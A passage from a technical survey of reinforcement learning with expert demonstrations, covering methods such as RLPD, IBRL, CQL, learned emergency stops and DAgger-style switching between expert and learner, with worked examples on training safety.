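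When the expert is a program, the learner can imitate it in any state. *Bridging the Gap* (Goldsztejn and Brafman, 2024) trains a TD3 learner in a simulated hospital, using as its expert DWA, a standard path-planning program for mobile robots. The algorithm, E2TD3, fills the initial buffer by running the planner with random noise added to its actions, which gives the critic data on the expert's actions and others near them. During training, it also queries the planner at every step and stores the recommended action $a_e$ beside the action the learner took, as $(s, a, a_e, r, s')$. The actor's loss includes the squared distance between the actor's action and $a_e$. This imitation term therefore covers states that the learner reached by its own mistakes, which a fixed set of recordings might not include.

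Over about 40 test episodes, E2TD3's policy averaged a reward of 53.7, compared with 15.8 for the planner and $-3.2$ for TD3 without expert help. The 95% confidence intervals are wide and overlap. The policy also came too close to obstacles more often than the planner did. Goldsztejn and Brafman introduced the noisy starting data and the imitation term together, so their results don't show how much either contributed.

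### RLPD and the half-and-half batch

Reinforcement Learning with Prior Data (RLPD), which Ball, Smith and colleagues presented in *Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* (2023), goes back to using the expert only as a source of data. Half of every batch comes from the prior data and half from the learner's own experience. RLPD has no imitation term or pre-training, and its prior data need not come from an expert.

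Suppose the prior data contain 2,500 transitions, about the number in Vecerik and colleagues' 100 demonstrations, and the learner has collected 100,000 of its own. Under uniform sampling, expert data would make up 2.4% of each batch on average. With half-and-half batches they make up 50%, and the algorithm draws each expert transition 40 times as often as each of the learner's. RLPD does not correct for this with importance weights, so the expert data have more influence on the critic.

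RLPD combines the fixed share with three measures that make the critic learn quickly without becoming unstable:

- **Many updates per step.** As in DDPGfD, they extract more from each transition, but they also give the critic more opportunity to overfit to a small buffer.
- **An ensemble of critics.** The networks start from different random weights and so make partly different errors. Using a low estimate from among them reduces overestimation, as TD3 does with two critics.
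- **Layer normalisation.** This rescales the signals inside the network to a standard size. If $h$ is the vector entering the last layer and $w$ that layer's weights, then, apart from a constant offset, $|Q| = |w \cdot h| \le \|w\|\,\|h\|$. Keeping $\|h\|$ within limits stops the estimate for an unfamiliar action from growing without bound. The estimate may still be wrong, but it cannot be arbitrarily large while the weights stay moderate.

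Together these measures largely replace DDPGfD's priorities. The bonus $\epsilon_D$ kept demonstrations in the batches as the learner's own data accumulated, and a fixed share does this with a single number. The error term focused updates on transitions from which a reward was still spreading to earlier states. That focus matters less when the algorithm makes enough updates to revisit every demonstration often.

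### Imitation-bootstrapped reinforcement learning

Hu, Mirchandani and Sadigh (2024) turned the recordings into a second policy in *Imitation Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (IBRL). They first train an imitation policy on the demonstrations and keep it separate from the learner, so reinforcement learning cannot erase it. At each step both policies propose an action, and the system executes whichever has the higher value according to the target critic. The critic's own training target uses the same choice:

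$$y = r + \gamma \max_{a' \in \{a^{IL},\, a^{RL}\}} Q'(s', a'),$$

where $a^{IL}$ is the imitation policy's action and $a^{RL}$ the learner's. If the imitation policy's action is worth 6 in the next state and the learner's only 4, the target uses 6, so the learner gets credit for reaching a state that the imitation policy can handle. A softer version chooses between the two at random, favouring the higher value. IBRL thus includes a learned switching rule, and it depends on the critic in the same way as the Q-filter does.

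### Current practice in 2025 and 2026

Recent methods have largely kept the half-and-half batch. They differ in what they add to preserve the expert's behaviour while the critic is still unreliable.

Shen and Sloth (September 2025) found in *Solving Robotics Tasks with Prior Demonstration via Exploration-Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning* that IBRL often overestimated the value of the learner's unfamiliar actions and passed over good ones from the imitation policy. Their modified version, DRLR, estimates the imitation policy's average value only in states from the demonstrations, where the critic has suitable data. It compares this with the learner's average value in states from the replay buffer, and the policy with the higher average acts. The averages are taken over different states, so the imitation policy may be selected merely because the demonstrations pass through more favourable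 ones. DRLR also replaces TD3 with SAC.

On a simulated drawer-opening task with 30 demonstrations and a sparse reward, the average score rose from 683 with IBRL to 3,053 with DRLR. The new comparison alone gave 2,475, and SAC alone gave 2,150. On a simpler task, loading the bucket of a wheel loader, the score rose only from 71.7 to 81.8. These figures come from two random seeds and five test episodes per method.

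Shen and Sloth then ran the bucket policy, which had learned in simulation with ten expert demonstrations, on a real wheel loader. All 25 attempts succeeded, filling the bucket on average to 86% with wet sand and 79% with stone, compared with 94% and 90% in simulation. An operator controlled the forward motion. Before these trials, the researchers had switched to a simpler controller because the boom and bucket vibrated on entering the pile with the original force controller. The results are evidence that a policy trained this way can work on a real machine, but the trials did not test whether training on one is safe.

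Palenicek, Vogt and colleagues, in *XQCfD* (May 2026), returned to the drop in performance after behavioural cloning. On four tasks with a simulated robot hand, they found that earlier methods needed between 100,000 and a million steps to get back to the level of the cloned policy. Their algorithm pre-trains both the actor and the critic, uses half-and-half batches, and maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[Q(s,a)\right] - \alpha\, D_{KL}\left(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{BC}\right).$$

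Here $\pi_{BC}$ is the cloned policy, and the KL divergence $D_{KL}$ measures how far the learner's distribution of actions has moved from it. For two normal distributions with the same spread $\sigma$, it equals $(\mu_1 - \mu_2)^2 / 2\sigma^2$, so the same difference in means is penalized more when the cloned policy is confident (small $\sigma$). If the means differ by 0.2, the penalty is 2 at $\sigma = 0.1$ but only 0.02 at $\sigma = 1$. An ordinary network may be confident even in states far from any demonstration, and the penalty would then hold the learner to arbitrary actions. In such states, XQCfD's network reverts to a wide, nearly uniform distribution over actions, which leaves the learner free to explore.

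Palenicek and colleagues tested XQCfD on 11 manipulation tasks with sparse rewards, using ten random seeds and, for most tasks, 200 demonstrations. The strongest alternatives needed about a million more steps to match it on a pick-and-place task, and about 500,000 more on two other tasks. It was the only reinforcement learning method to succeed at all on two of the hardest tasks, though on one of them, stacking three blocks, it improved on cloning by only 10%. Without the KL term, it failed completely on 6 of the 11 tasks. On two tasks where the cloned policy succeeded only 20 to 30% of the time, XQCfD did little or no better than simply mixing in the demonstrations.

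RLPD's half-and-half batches can work without an ensemble or many updates per step, since XQCfD uses neither. The direct comparison between the two methods is less conclusive, because Palenicek and colleagues could not tune RLPD to solve one of the three groups of tasks, and its creators had tuned it separately for each environment.

*Harnessing human expertise for high-precision robotic assembly in industrialized construction* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also used RLPD's 1:1 ratio. A simulated robot arm had to fit a window panel into an opening with 2 mm of clearance on each side. The learner pre-trained on 50 demonstrations, collected 10,000 transitions without updating, and then learned for the rest of a three-hour session while a person could take over. Its algorithm, QC-FQL, chooses a sequence of ten commands at a time, covering one second of motion, instead of a single command.

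QC-FQL's imitation term uses a model that can represent several manoeuvres. A jammed panel may come free if the robot pivots it left or right, but the average of the two motions would leave it stuck. Penalising the actor's squared distance from the recorded actions would push it towards that average.

The table gives success rates over 100 test runs without human help. The panel started on a rack in the first setting and at a random position on the ground in the second.

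| Training method | From the rack | From the ground |
|---|---|---|
| SAC with demonstrations in the buffer | 0% | 0% |
| QC-FQL, pre-training only | 78% | 75% |
| QC-FQL, pre-training and collection without updates | 85% | 87% |
| QC-FQL, online learning without takeovers | 87% | 76% |
| QC-FQL, online learning with takeovers | 100% | 100% |

Each figure comes from a single reported training session. The methods in the second and third rows give an idea of the noise, because neither updated its policy after pre-training, yet their scores differ by 7 and 12 percentage points. Given that noise, online learning without takeovers did not clearly improve the success rate over pre-training, although successful runs became faster. The complete method's lead is more convincing, but Jin and colleagues combined takeovers with everything else and did not test other sampling ratios. Neither did Shen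 and Sloth, or Palenicek and colleagues. Half is therefore a convenient default in these studies, and none shows that it is the best share.

The final table compares the methods in this section. The Q-filter has no row because it is a loss term that any method with an actor could use.

| Method | Expert share of each batch | Imitation term | Pre-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDPGfD (2017) | Varies with priorities | None | An input to the algorithm, with no steps given |
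| Cycle-of-Learning (2019) | 25% | Squared distance from recorded actions | Actor and critic |
| RLPD (2023) | 50% | None | None |
| E2TD3 (2024) | No fixed share | Squared distance from the planner's action | None |
| IBRL (2024) | No fixed share | None in the learner's loss | Separate imitation policy |
| DRLR (2025) | 50% | None in the learner's loss | Separate imitation policy |
| XQCfD (2026) | 50% | KL divergence from the cloned policy | Actor and critic |
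| QC-FQL with takeovers (2026) | 50% | Squared distance from a model of past behaviour | Actor and critic |

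## Does expert data in the buffer make training safe?

Demonstrations usually make a learner competent sooner, and a competent learner tends to crash less often, but in general they don't guarantee safety. Good demonstrations contain few failures, so they provide little or no evidence about fatal actions for training the critic. The maximum in the critic's training target can still include these actions. Since the learner, not the expert, chooses the actions the system executes, a wrong estimate can lead directly to an accident.

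### A corridor beside a drop

Suppose a learner has to walk through a corridor of four cells, with a wall on its left and a drop on its right. Reaching the goal beyond cell 4 earns a reward of 1. Stepping right earns $-1$ and ends the episode, while stepping left leaves the learner where it was. The discount factor is 0.9. The expert always walks forward, so the recordings contain no steps to either side.

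Before training, every Q-value is 0 except one: by chance, the estimate for stepping right in cell 3 is 2.0. Repeated Q-learning updates on the recordings then lead to these values:

| Cell | True value of "forward" | Learned value of "forward" | Estimate for "right" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.73 | 1.62 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.81 | 1.80 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 2.0 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |

The target for walking forward from cell 2 is $0.9 \times \max(0.9,\ 0,\ 2.0) = 1.8$, and the target for cell 1 is $0.9 \times 1.8 = 1.62$. Both cells are safe and the expert acted correctly in both, but their values now include a reward that doesn't exist. A greedy learner walks forward twice and then steps off the edge, for a return of $-0.81$ instead of the estimated 1.62.

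The learner gets the missing evidence only when it falls. With a learning rate of 0.5, the estimate drops from 2.0 to $0.5 \times 2.0 + 0.5 \times (-1) = 0.5$, and from then on the learner walks forward in cell 3. If the estimate had started at 5, the learner would have had to fall twice to correct it. *Leave no Trace* (2017) states the general limitation that an agent cannot learn to avoid a dangerous state until it has visited that state or a similar one.

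A larger penalty for falling doesn't prevent the first fall either, because the penalty enters the estimates only after the learner has received it. It does affect later behavior. In *Safety Augmented Value Estimation from Demonstrations (SAVED)* (2019), learners without a model of the environment received demonstrations and an extra penalty for violating constraints. A large penalty taught them to avoid an obstacle, but they took much longer to learn the task.

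DQfD's margin loss would prevent the error in the table. With its margin of 0.8, it keeps the values of both sideways steps in cell 3 at or below 0.1, and the target for cell 2 returns to 0.81. *Learning from Pixels with Expert Observations* (2023) describes a stricter version for large action spaces, which lowers the value of every action that violates the margin instead of only the highest-valued one.

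But neither version distinguishes harmless actions from fatal ones. The true value of bumping against the wall is 0.81 and that of falling is $-1$, yet the margin loss treats both simply as actions the expert did not take. If an obstacle later blocks the way forward, nothing in the loss teaches the learner to prefer the wall to the drop. The loss also applies only in recorded states, so if the corridor opens onto a ledge where the expert never walked, the estimates there remain arbitrary.

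Even perfect estimates would not make training safe while the learner explores at random. DQfD takes 1% of its actions at random, so the chance of at least one random action in 1,000 steps is $1 - 0.99^{1000}$, or more than 99.99%. In the corridor, one action in three is fatal, so the chance of at least one random fall in 1,000 steps is about 96%. The noise that DDPG adds to its actions creates the same kind of risk. Switching exploration off removes this risk, but a wrong estimate can still make the learner fall.

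### Extrapolation error

The error in cell 3 is an example of what Fujimoto, Meger and Precup call extrapolation error in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (2018). It arises when the target uses the value of a next action that is rare or absent in the data. They name three causes. The data may contain nothing similar to the action. When outcomes are random, a few samples may misrepresent how likely each one is. And training gives most weight to the most frequent transitions, so the estimates may be poor for the states and actions the current policy would visit.

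Fujimoto and colleagues tested DDPG on a simulated one-legged hopping robot without letting it collect its own data. In one test, it trained on a million transitions from an expert, another DDPG agent that had already been trained. The new learner soon chose non-expert actions that its critic overrated, its value estimates diverged, and it failed to learn. In another test, two DDPG agents trained on the same growing buffer, but only one collected the data. The other did much worse in every trial.

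An agent can correct an overestimate by trying the action. In a video game this loses a life, but on a real machine it may cause the accident that the demonstrations were meant to prevent. Without new data, the error remains. Fujimoto and colleagues proved that tabular Q-learning on a fixed dataset solves a slightly different problem, in which every untried action ends the episode with a reward equal to its initial estimate. In the corridor, the estimate for stepping right in cell 3 would therefore stay at 2.0.

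Their remedy, Batch-Constrained deep Q-learning (BCQ), chooses only among actions that resemble those in the data. A generative model proposes such actions, a second network adjusts them slightly, and the critic picks the best. They proved that in finite, deterministic environments, the tabular version does at least as well as the policy that produced the data, starting from any recorded state.

In that special case, data alone can prevent failure. A learner that only repeats recorded actions from recorded states will only reach recorded states, so it cannot fail if the data contain no failures and no unexplained gaps. This no longer holds if the same action can have different outcomes, or if a continuous state never recurs exactly. Such a learner also cannot discover actions that the expert never took. *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) found that when a single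 policy produced all the data, even methods designed for fixed datasets failed to outperform that policy.

### Conservative Q-learning

Another remedy is to lower the critic's estimates for actions outside the data. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, add a term to the usual loss. Their method, CQL, minimises

$$\alpha\, \mathbb{E}_{s \sim D}\left[\log \sum_a e^{Q(s,a)} - \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \hat\pi_\beta}\left[Q(s,a)\right]\right] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,a,r,s') \sim D}\left[\left(Q(s,a) - y\right)^2\right].$$

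Here $D$ is the dataset, $\hat\pi_\beta$ is the distribution of actions recorded in each state, $y$ is the usual one-step target and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the new term. The logarithm of the summed exponentials is a smooth version of the maximum, so minimizing the first part of the loss lowers the highest estimates and raises those of recorded actions.

In cell 3 of the corridor, the estimates are 0.9 for forward, 0 for left and 2.0 for right. The smooth maximum is $\log(e^{0.9} + e^{0} + e^{2.0}) \approx 2.38$, so the bracket equals $2.38 - 0.9 = 1.48$. Its gradient is 0.68 for right, 0.09 for left and $-0.77$ for forward, so gradient descent lowers the dangerous overestimate for right the most. The squared error keeps the value of walking forward close to its target, but nothing in the data keeps the value of stepping right from falling. Unlike the margin loss, the CQL term never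 reaches zero, so it keeps lowering that value, though more and more slowly.

With continuous actions, an algorithm can estimate the smooth maximum from sampled actions. *Task-Space Imitation Guidance for Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the smooth maximum instead of a simple average because it concentrates on high-valued candidates. EGPO, in which an expert can take over during training, also uses CQL.

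Kumar and colleagues proved that, with a large enough $\alpha$, the learned critic with high probability does not overestimate the policy's expected value at states in the dataset. For simplicity, the derivation assumes that every action has nonzero probability in the data, which is not true of an expert who always walks forward.

This lowers the risk of an accident because the learner is less likely to choose an action merely because its value is unknown. But it only bounds expected return, and a policy with a good expected return can still fail. Ignoring discounting, a policy in the corridor that falls with probability $p$ and otherwise reaches the goal has an expected return of $(1-p) - p = 1 - 2p$. If its true value is at least 0.5, it may still fall in up to 25% of runs. If the goal paid 10 instead of 1, it could fall in up to 86% of runs under the same bound. Random exploration adds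 further risk because the bound doesn't cover noise added to the evaluated policy.

Increasing $\alpha$ has a drawback. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a tutorial, notes that CQL tends to underestimate values too much. The learner may then keep to the expert's actions even where better ones are safe.

*Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (2020) reverses the direction of CQL's bias by training a second critic to overestimate the probability of failure. This is closer to what safety requires, but such a critic has to learn from failures as well as successes, and expert demonstrations contain few or no failures.

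### Learned emergency stops

Instead of changing the critic, a method can use demonstrations to limit where the learner goes. Ainsworth, Barnes and Srinivasa (2019), in *Mo' States Mo' Problems*, end an episode whenever the learner leaves the region the expert normally visits. Their method needs only the expert's states, so a video without recorded actions may be enough. It works as follows:

1. Record $n$ runs by the expert.
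2. For each state, calculate the share of runs that passed through it.
3. Remove the least-visited states, as long as their shares add up to no more than an allowance $\xi$.
4. Train any reinforcement learning algorithm, but end the episode without further reward when the learner enters a removed state.

The guarantee concerns regret, the difference between the total reward the expert would have earned and what the learner earned in the same number of steps. Part of it is reward lost while learning, which shrinks because the learner has fewer states to explore. The other part is a lasting loss from removing states that may have been useful. If an episode lasts $H$ steps and each step pays between 0 and 1, the theorem bounds this lasting loss per episode:

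$$J(\pi_e) - J(\hat\pi^*) \le (\xi + \epsilon)H,$$

with probability at least $1 - |S|\,e^{-2\epsilon^2 n/|S|^2}$. Here $J$ is the expected reward per episode, $\pi_e$ is the expert, $\hat\pi^*$ is the best policy under the stops, $|S|$ is the number of states and $\epsilon$ is any positive allowance for estimation error.

With 100 steps per episode and $\xi = \epsilon = 0.05$, the lasting loss is at most 10 out of a possible 100. The theorem's data requirement is very conservative, however. With 100 states, the bound would need about 15 million recorded runs to hold with 95% probability, but Ainsworth and colleagues got very good results on a slippery grid world with as few as 10.

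A bound on regret doesn't guarantee safety, because regret counts a failure only as lost reward. If each step's reward is between 0 and 1, a crash on the first step of a 100-step episode adds at most 100 to the regret, however much damage it does. The learning algorithms' own regret bounds typically grow with the square root of the number of steps, which allows crashes to continue forever as long as they become rarer.

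Another problem is that the stop triggers only after the learner has left the permitted region. In the corridor, the first state outside that region is the bottom of the drop. A stop can protect a machine if the states around the region are recoverable and the machine can halt while still in one of them, but the theorem assumes neither condition.

The experiments measured reward and learning speed, not failures. On the grid world, removing half of the states made Q-learning much faster and reduced its final performance only slightly. Ainsworth and colleagues also tested DDPG on a pendulum and a simulated running cheetah, using upper and lower limits on the state variables. Over 48 random seeds, training with emergency stops was faster and more consistent. Without them, the cheetah often ended up scooting along on its back instead of running. Emergency stops are therefore a good way to save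 training time in simulation, where resetting is easy.

### Learning constraints that nobody has written down

Sometimes designers cannot list what the learner must avoid, even though the expert avoids it. Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026) address this case with SafeQIL in *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*. Their learner receives the task reward and a set of safe demonstrations, but no cost signal for constraint violations.

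SafeQIL builds on SAC and draws half of each batch from the demonstrations. A separate discriminator network learns to tell the expert's states from those in the learner's buffer, and outputs the probability $\phi(s)$ that the expert might visit state $s$. This probability changes the critic's training in two ways.

The first change penalizes unfamiliar states. The critic's loss combines an ordinary target, weighted more heavily when $\phi(s)$ is high, with one that uses $\log \phi(s)$ instead of the task reward. The penalty is about $-0.1$ when $\phi(s) = 0.9$ and $-4.6$ when $\phi(s) = 0.01$.

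The second change is a ceiling on the values of unfamiliar states. The algorithm finds the most similar state in the demonstrations and computes a target $\hat{Q}$ from the expert's action there. It then adds the loss

$$\left(\max\left(Q(s,a), \hat{Q}\right) - \hat{Q}\right)^2,$$

weighted by $1 - \phi(s)$. With a ceiling of 3, an estimate of 5 gives a loss of 4 before weighting, while an estimate of 2 gives none. The learner may therefore consider an unfamiliar action worse than the expert's, but has to pay for considering it better.

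Papadopoulos and Vouros give a theorem that no action outside the demonstrations has a higher value than the lowest-valued demonstrated action. The theorem requires a yes-or-no test of whether a state is safe. Their algorithm uses a probability instead, and they acknowledge that the inequality may then fail.

SafeQIL was tested on four simulated navigation and object-handling tasks, with 40 human demonstrations for each. The table gives the average reward and safety cost per episode after training. SAC was trained without demonstrations and did not account for the constraints.

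| Task | SAC: reward / cost | SafeQIL: reward / cost | Human: reward / cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point robot, reach a goal | 27.5 / 49.2 | 5.3 / 34.2 | 11.4 / 0 |
| Point robot, circle within limits | 58.8 / 392.2 | 27.1 / 29.3 | 24.3 / 0 |
| Car, press buttons | 19.5 / 299.3 | $-3.8$ / 70.1 | 14.1 / 0 |
| Car, push an object | 1.5 / 245.4 | $-0.6$ / 57.2 | 7.5 / 0 |

SafeQIL reduced the cost by 30% to 92%, a substantial improvement for a learner that never sees a cost signal. But the human demonstrators had no violations, and SafeQIL's average reward was negative in both car tasks. One likely reason is that the discriminator measures unfamiliarity rather than danger, so it penalises harmless detours as well as hazards.

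The evidence for the ceiling is weak. Without it, the average cost on the first task fell from 34.2 to 29.0, although results varied more between the three random seeds. SafeQIL and most of the methods compared with it generally got worse when given two, four or eight times as many demonstrations. Papadopoulos and Vouros suspect that the demonstrator's style drifted between recording sessions, so that similar states came with conflicting actions.

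All these costs were measured in test episodes after training, so they describe the finished learner. During training, SafeQIL chooses every action itself and must enter an unfamiliar state before it can store that state in the buffer.

### When every intermediate policy is stable

Manna, Naha and Adib Yaghmaie (2025), in *Expert-Guided Online Reinforcement Learning for Stable and Sample-Efficient Control of Dynamical Systems*, make a much stronger claim about training itself. They prove that, for one class of systems, every policy their method produces during training is stabilising, meaning that it keeps the system's state from growing without bound. The method, EDORL, adds an imitation term to the actor's objective but trains the critic only on the learner's own data.

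The class is linear time-invariant systems, whose next state is a fixed linear function of the present state and control, plus random noise:

$$x_{k+1} = A x_k + B u_k + w_k, \qquad u_k = K x_k + z_k.$$

The learner adjusts the matrix $K$, called the gain, and $z_k$ is exploration noise. A gain is stabilising if all eigenvalues of $A + BK$ have an absolute value below 1, so that the effect of any disturbance dies out. Training minimises

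$$J(K) + \frac{\alpha}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\left\|K x + z - \pi_b(x,z)\right\|^2,$$

where $J(K)$ is the long-run average cost, $\pi_b$ is a policy cloned from the expert, and the expectation covers the expert's states and the noise.

A system with one state variable shows why this works. Let $x_{k+1} = 1.2x_k + u_k + w_k$, with noise of variance 1 and no exploration noise. Without control, the state grows by 20% per step. With gain $K$, the multiplier is $1.2 + K$, so $K$ must lie between $-2.2$ and $-0.2$. The long-run variance of the state is

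$$\frac{1}{1 - (1.2 + K)^2},$$

which is 1.3 at $K = -0.7$, 5.3 at $K = -0.3$ and about 50 at $K = -0.21$. The cost rises without limit as the gain approaches the edge of the stable range. A method that starts inside the range and never lets its objective increase therefore cannot creep over the edge. It could still jump over it with a large step, so the proof also limits the step size.

The full theorem requires the following:

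1. The state is fully measured, the cost is quadratic and penalises every state and control variable, and noise reaches every direction of the state space.
2. The expert data and the cloned policy stay fixed, and the data vary in every direction. Formally, $\mathbb{E}[xx^\top] \succeq \sigma I$ for some $\sigma > 0$.
3. A closed, bounded and convex set of stabilising gains contains every gain that is at least as good as the starting one, with some room to spare.
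4. The imitation term is strong enough: $\alpha\sigma$ exceeds a number that measures how far $J$ departs from convexity on that set.
5. The first gain is already stabilising.
6. Each update uses the exact gradient and a sufficiently small step.

Under these conditions, training also converges to a single best gain. The expert data matter mainly for this convergence, because the imitation term makes the objective convex enough to have one minimum. The stability argument relies on the rising cost and the small steps, so it would hold even with $\alpha = 0$. An expert could still be needed in practice to provide the first stabilising gain.

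The theorem does not cover the version of EDORL used in the experiments, which estimates its gradients from samples with a neural critic. Manna and colleagues leave the analysis of that version to future work. In their tests, EDORL reached the expert's level on a simulated hopping robot after about 200,000 gradient steps, compared with 700,000 without expert data. They did not report how often either learner lost control during training.

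Stability also does not rule out failure. If the noise is Gaussian, even a stable system will eventually exceed any fixed limit on its state. Most learning problems also have no barrier like the one in $J(K)$. In the corridor, the penalty for a fall is only 1, and the learned values do not decrease as the learner nears the edge, so nothing in the objective keeps a policy away from it.

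## What rules decide who acts, the expert or the learner?

An expert who can take control protects the system only if control changes hands at the right moments. Let the switch variable $b_t$ be 1 when the system executes the expert's proposed action $a^E_t$ at step $t$, and 0 when it executes the learner's, $a^L_t$. If a rule sets $b_t = 1$ with probability $p_t(s)$, the behaviour policy is the mixture

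$$\beta_t(a \mid s) = p_t(s)\,\pi_E(a \mid s) + \left(1-p_t(s)\right)\pi_L(a \mid s).$$

*When (and How) to Trust the Expert* (Berthelot, Preux and Akrour, 2026) uses this form for its method, EDGE, in which $p_t(s)$ rises with the estimated advantage of the expert's action. Most other rules are deterministic, so $p_t(s)$ is either 0 or 1. If a rule also takes the learner's proposed action as input, the probability depends on that action too.

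Switching rules differ mainly in what they test: elapsed time, disagreement between the two actions, distance to danger, estimated value, uncertainty, or a person's judgement. Several of the best-known rules come from imitation learning. They can also be used in off-policy learning, but imitation experiments are not evidence of how the mixed data would affect a critic.

### Strict rules, learned rules and the case between them

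Most rules that react to the situation compare a score with a limit:

$$b_t = 1 \quad \text{if} \quad f(s_t, a^L_t) > c.$$

- In a **strict switching condition**, the designers fix both the score $f$ and the limit $c$ before training. The system checks the condition before every action, and the expert acts unless the learner passes. The same state and action get the same verdict at the start of training and at the end.
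- A **learned switching rule** fits the limit, or a model built to make the decision, to data. Its verdicts can change during training, and they can be wrong where data are scarce.
- A **fixed test on a learned quantity** lies between the two. The comparison never changes, but the score comes from a network trained for another purpose, such as the critic.

Suppose a safety driver is the expert in a self-driving car. A strict rule gives the driver control whenever the radar measures less than 20 metres to the car ahead. A fixed test on a learned quantity gives the driver control whenever the critic's value for the learner's action is below 5. A learned rule uses a classifier trained on the driver's past interventions.

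A strict condition for switching control can still be wrong. If the expert takes over only when the gap to the car ahead falls below twenty metres, the switch will always come too late at motorway speed. But engineers can analyse a fixed rule before the system runs. Simplex, a design in which a trusted controller takes over while the system can still recover, depends on such analysis.

### Rules based on elapsed time

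A schedule is also set in advance, but it gives the learner control without checking for danger. The classic example is DAgger, which Ross and colleagues introduced in 2011 to fix a weakness of behavioural cloning. A cloned policy that makes a mistake may enter states missing from the recordings and make more mistakes there.

Suppose a cloned policy has a 0.1% chance of a mistake at each step, and every action after the first mistake is also wrong. It will take an average of about 5 wrong actions in a 100-step episode and about 19 in a 200-step one. If it could recover immediately, the averages would be 0.1 and 0.2. In theory, the error of cloning grows with the square of the episode length, while DAgger's grows linearly, according to the summary in *Enhancing Reinforcement Learning Agents with Local Guides* (Daoudi, Robu and colleagues, 2023).

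DAgger gets the missing data by letting the learner make its mistakes:

1. At each step of a run, the expert acts with probability $p$ and the learner acts otherwise.
2. The expert labels every visited state with the action it would take there.
3. The algorithm adds these pairs to the dataset and retrains the learner on all of it.
4. It lowers $p$ and repeats the process.

In a driving experiment, *HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018) started DAgger with a probability $p = 0.85$ that the expert acts, and multiplied $p$ by 0.85 after each round, reaching 0.44 in the fifth and last round. Even at $p = 0.85$, the learner chooses about 15 of every 100 actions, at moments chosen regardless of danger.

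The coin toss also makes a human expert's job harder. At $p = 0.5$, each stretch of control lasts two steps on average, and half of the driver's inputs have no effect. Kelly and colleagues explain that people perceive this as lag in the controls and may change how they drive, which makes their labels less reliable. In their simulations, DAgger's learning became unstable in later rounds, and they suspect this was why.

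Jump-start reinforcement learning, from Uchendu and colleagues (2023), switches only once per episode. The expert begins and the learner finishes:

$$b_t = 1 \quad \text{if} \quad t < H.$$

In the curriculum version, the handover step $H$ starts at the full length of the episode and shrinks to 0 during training. If an episode has 100 steps and only the goal earns a reward, $H = 90$ leaves the learner with the last ten steps, starting close enough to the goal that random exploration has a fair chance of reaching it. When the handover moves to step 80, the learner only needs to reach states it can already handle.

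This method is meant to speed up learning. The expert never returns after the handover, so it cannot help when the end of the task is the dangerous part, as in landing an aircraft.

Berthelot and colleagues tested two versions, a curriculum and a warm start, both with SAC as the off-policy learner. In the warm start, the expert chooses every action for the first part of training, and the learner then continues alone. On a simulated flying task with a maximum score of 10,000, SAC without an expert scored $-6{,}099$, the curriculum 9,291 and the warm start 9,651. On a four-tank control task, where the expert was nearly as good as trained SAC, both versions did slightly worse than SAC alone.

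When the researchers deliberately mistuned the flying expert, the warm start's score fell to $-6{,}590$. They attribute this to a buffer filled with the expert's poor flying and to the lack of later help. Such data may contain few of the states that a good policy would visit. EDGE, which can call on the expert throughout training, scored higher but also fell sharply, from 9,409 to $-4{,}745$. These scores are returns, so they don't show how often the aircraft crashed during training.

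### Disagreement between the two actions

SafeDAgger, which Zhang and Cho published in 2017, lets the learner act only when it is likely to do nearly the same as the expert. Lemmel, Kranzl and colleagues (2025), in *TubeDAgger*, give the condition as

$$\left\| a^L - a^E \right\|_2 < \tau.$$

Suppose the limit is $\tau = 0.1$ and the expert would steer 0.20. A learner that would steer 0.27 may act, because the difference is 0.07. If the learner would steer 0.35, the difference is 0.15, so the expert acts.

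Computing the exact difference requires the expert's action at every step. SafeDAgger instead trains a second network, the doubt model, to predict from the state whether the difference will stay within the limit. This reduces the expert's work, but the rule is now learned, and if the doubt model wrongly predicts a small difference, the learner keeps control in a state where its action is too far from the expert's.

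Disagreement between the expert and the learner doesn't reliably measure danger, even if it is predicted perfectly. If the expert would pass an obstacle on the left and the learner would pass it on the right, their actions differ greatly although both are safe. On a narrow bridge, a difference of 0.07 might be enough to hit the railing. EGPO uses a similar rule in reinforcement learning, in which the expert takes over when the learner's action is too improbable under the expert's own policy.

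LazyDAgger (Hoque and colleagues, 2021) keeps the doubt model but uses two limits. The expert takes over when the predicted disagreement rises above the higher limit and returns control when the disagreement falls below the lower one. Suppose the predictions over six steps are 0.18, 0.21, 0.19, 0.22, 0.17 and 0.09. With a single limit of 0.2, control switches four times. With limits of 0.2 and 0.1, it switches only twice, to the expert at the second step and back to the learner at the sixth.

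LazyDAgger also adds noise to the expert's actions so that the data cover more states. Both algorithms are pure imitation.

### How two stable controllers can become unstable together

Frequent switching can also be dangerous. Kelly and colleagues point out that even when two policies are stable on their own, some ways of switching between them destabilise the system. Consider a machine with two errors, $x$ and $y$, that should both be zero. The expert and the learner change them as follows:

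$$\text{Expert: } (x, y) \rightarrow (2y,\ 0), \qquad \text{Learner: } (x, y) \rightarrow (0,\ 2x).$$

The expert removes the second error but creates a first error twice as large. The learner does the reverse. Starting from $(1,1)$, either of them alone brings both errors to zero in two steps, but alternating between them makes the error double at every step:

| Step | Expert alone | Learner alone | Alternating |
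|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |
| 1 | (2, 0) | (0, 2) | (2, 0) |
| 2 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 4) |
| 3 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (8, 0) |
| 4 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 16) |

Each controller briefly makes one error larger before removing it. The alternating rule always switches controllers before the error is removed, and the next controller doubles it again, so the error reaches 1,024 after ten steps.

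In this example, keeping each controller in charge for at least two steps solves the problem. LazyDAgger's two limits make short stretches of control less likely but do not rule them out. A safety argument therefore has to cover both the expert and the combined system, including its switching rule. A human expert may also overreact. Kelly and colleagues give the example of pilots who sense that they have lost some control over the aircraft, overcorrect, and end up working against the control system.

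### A person's judgement

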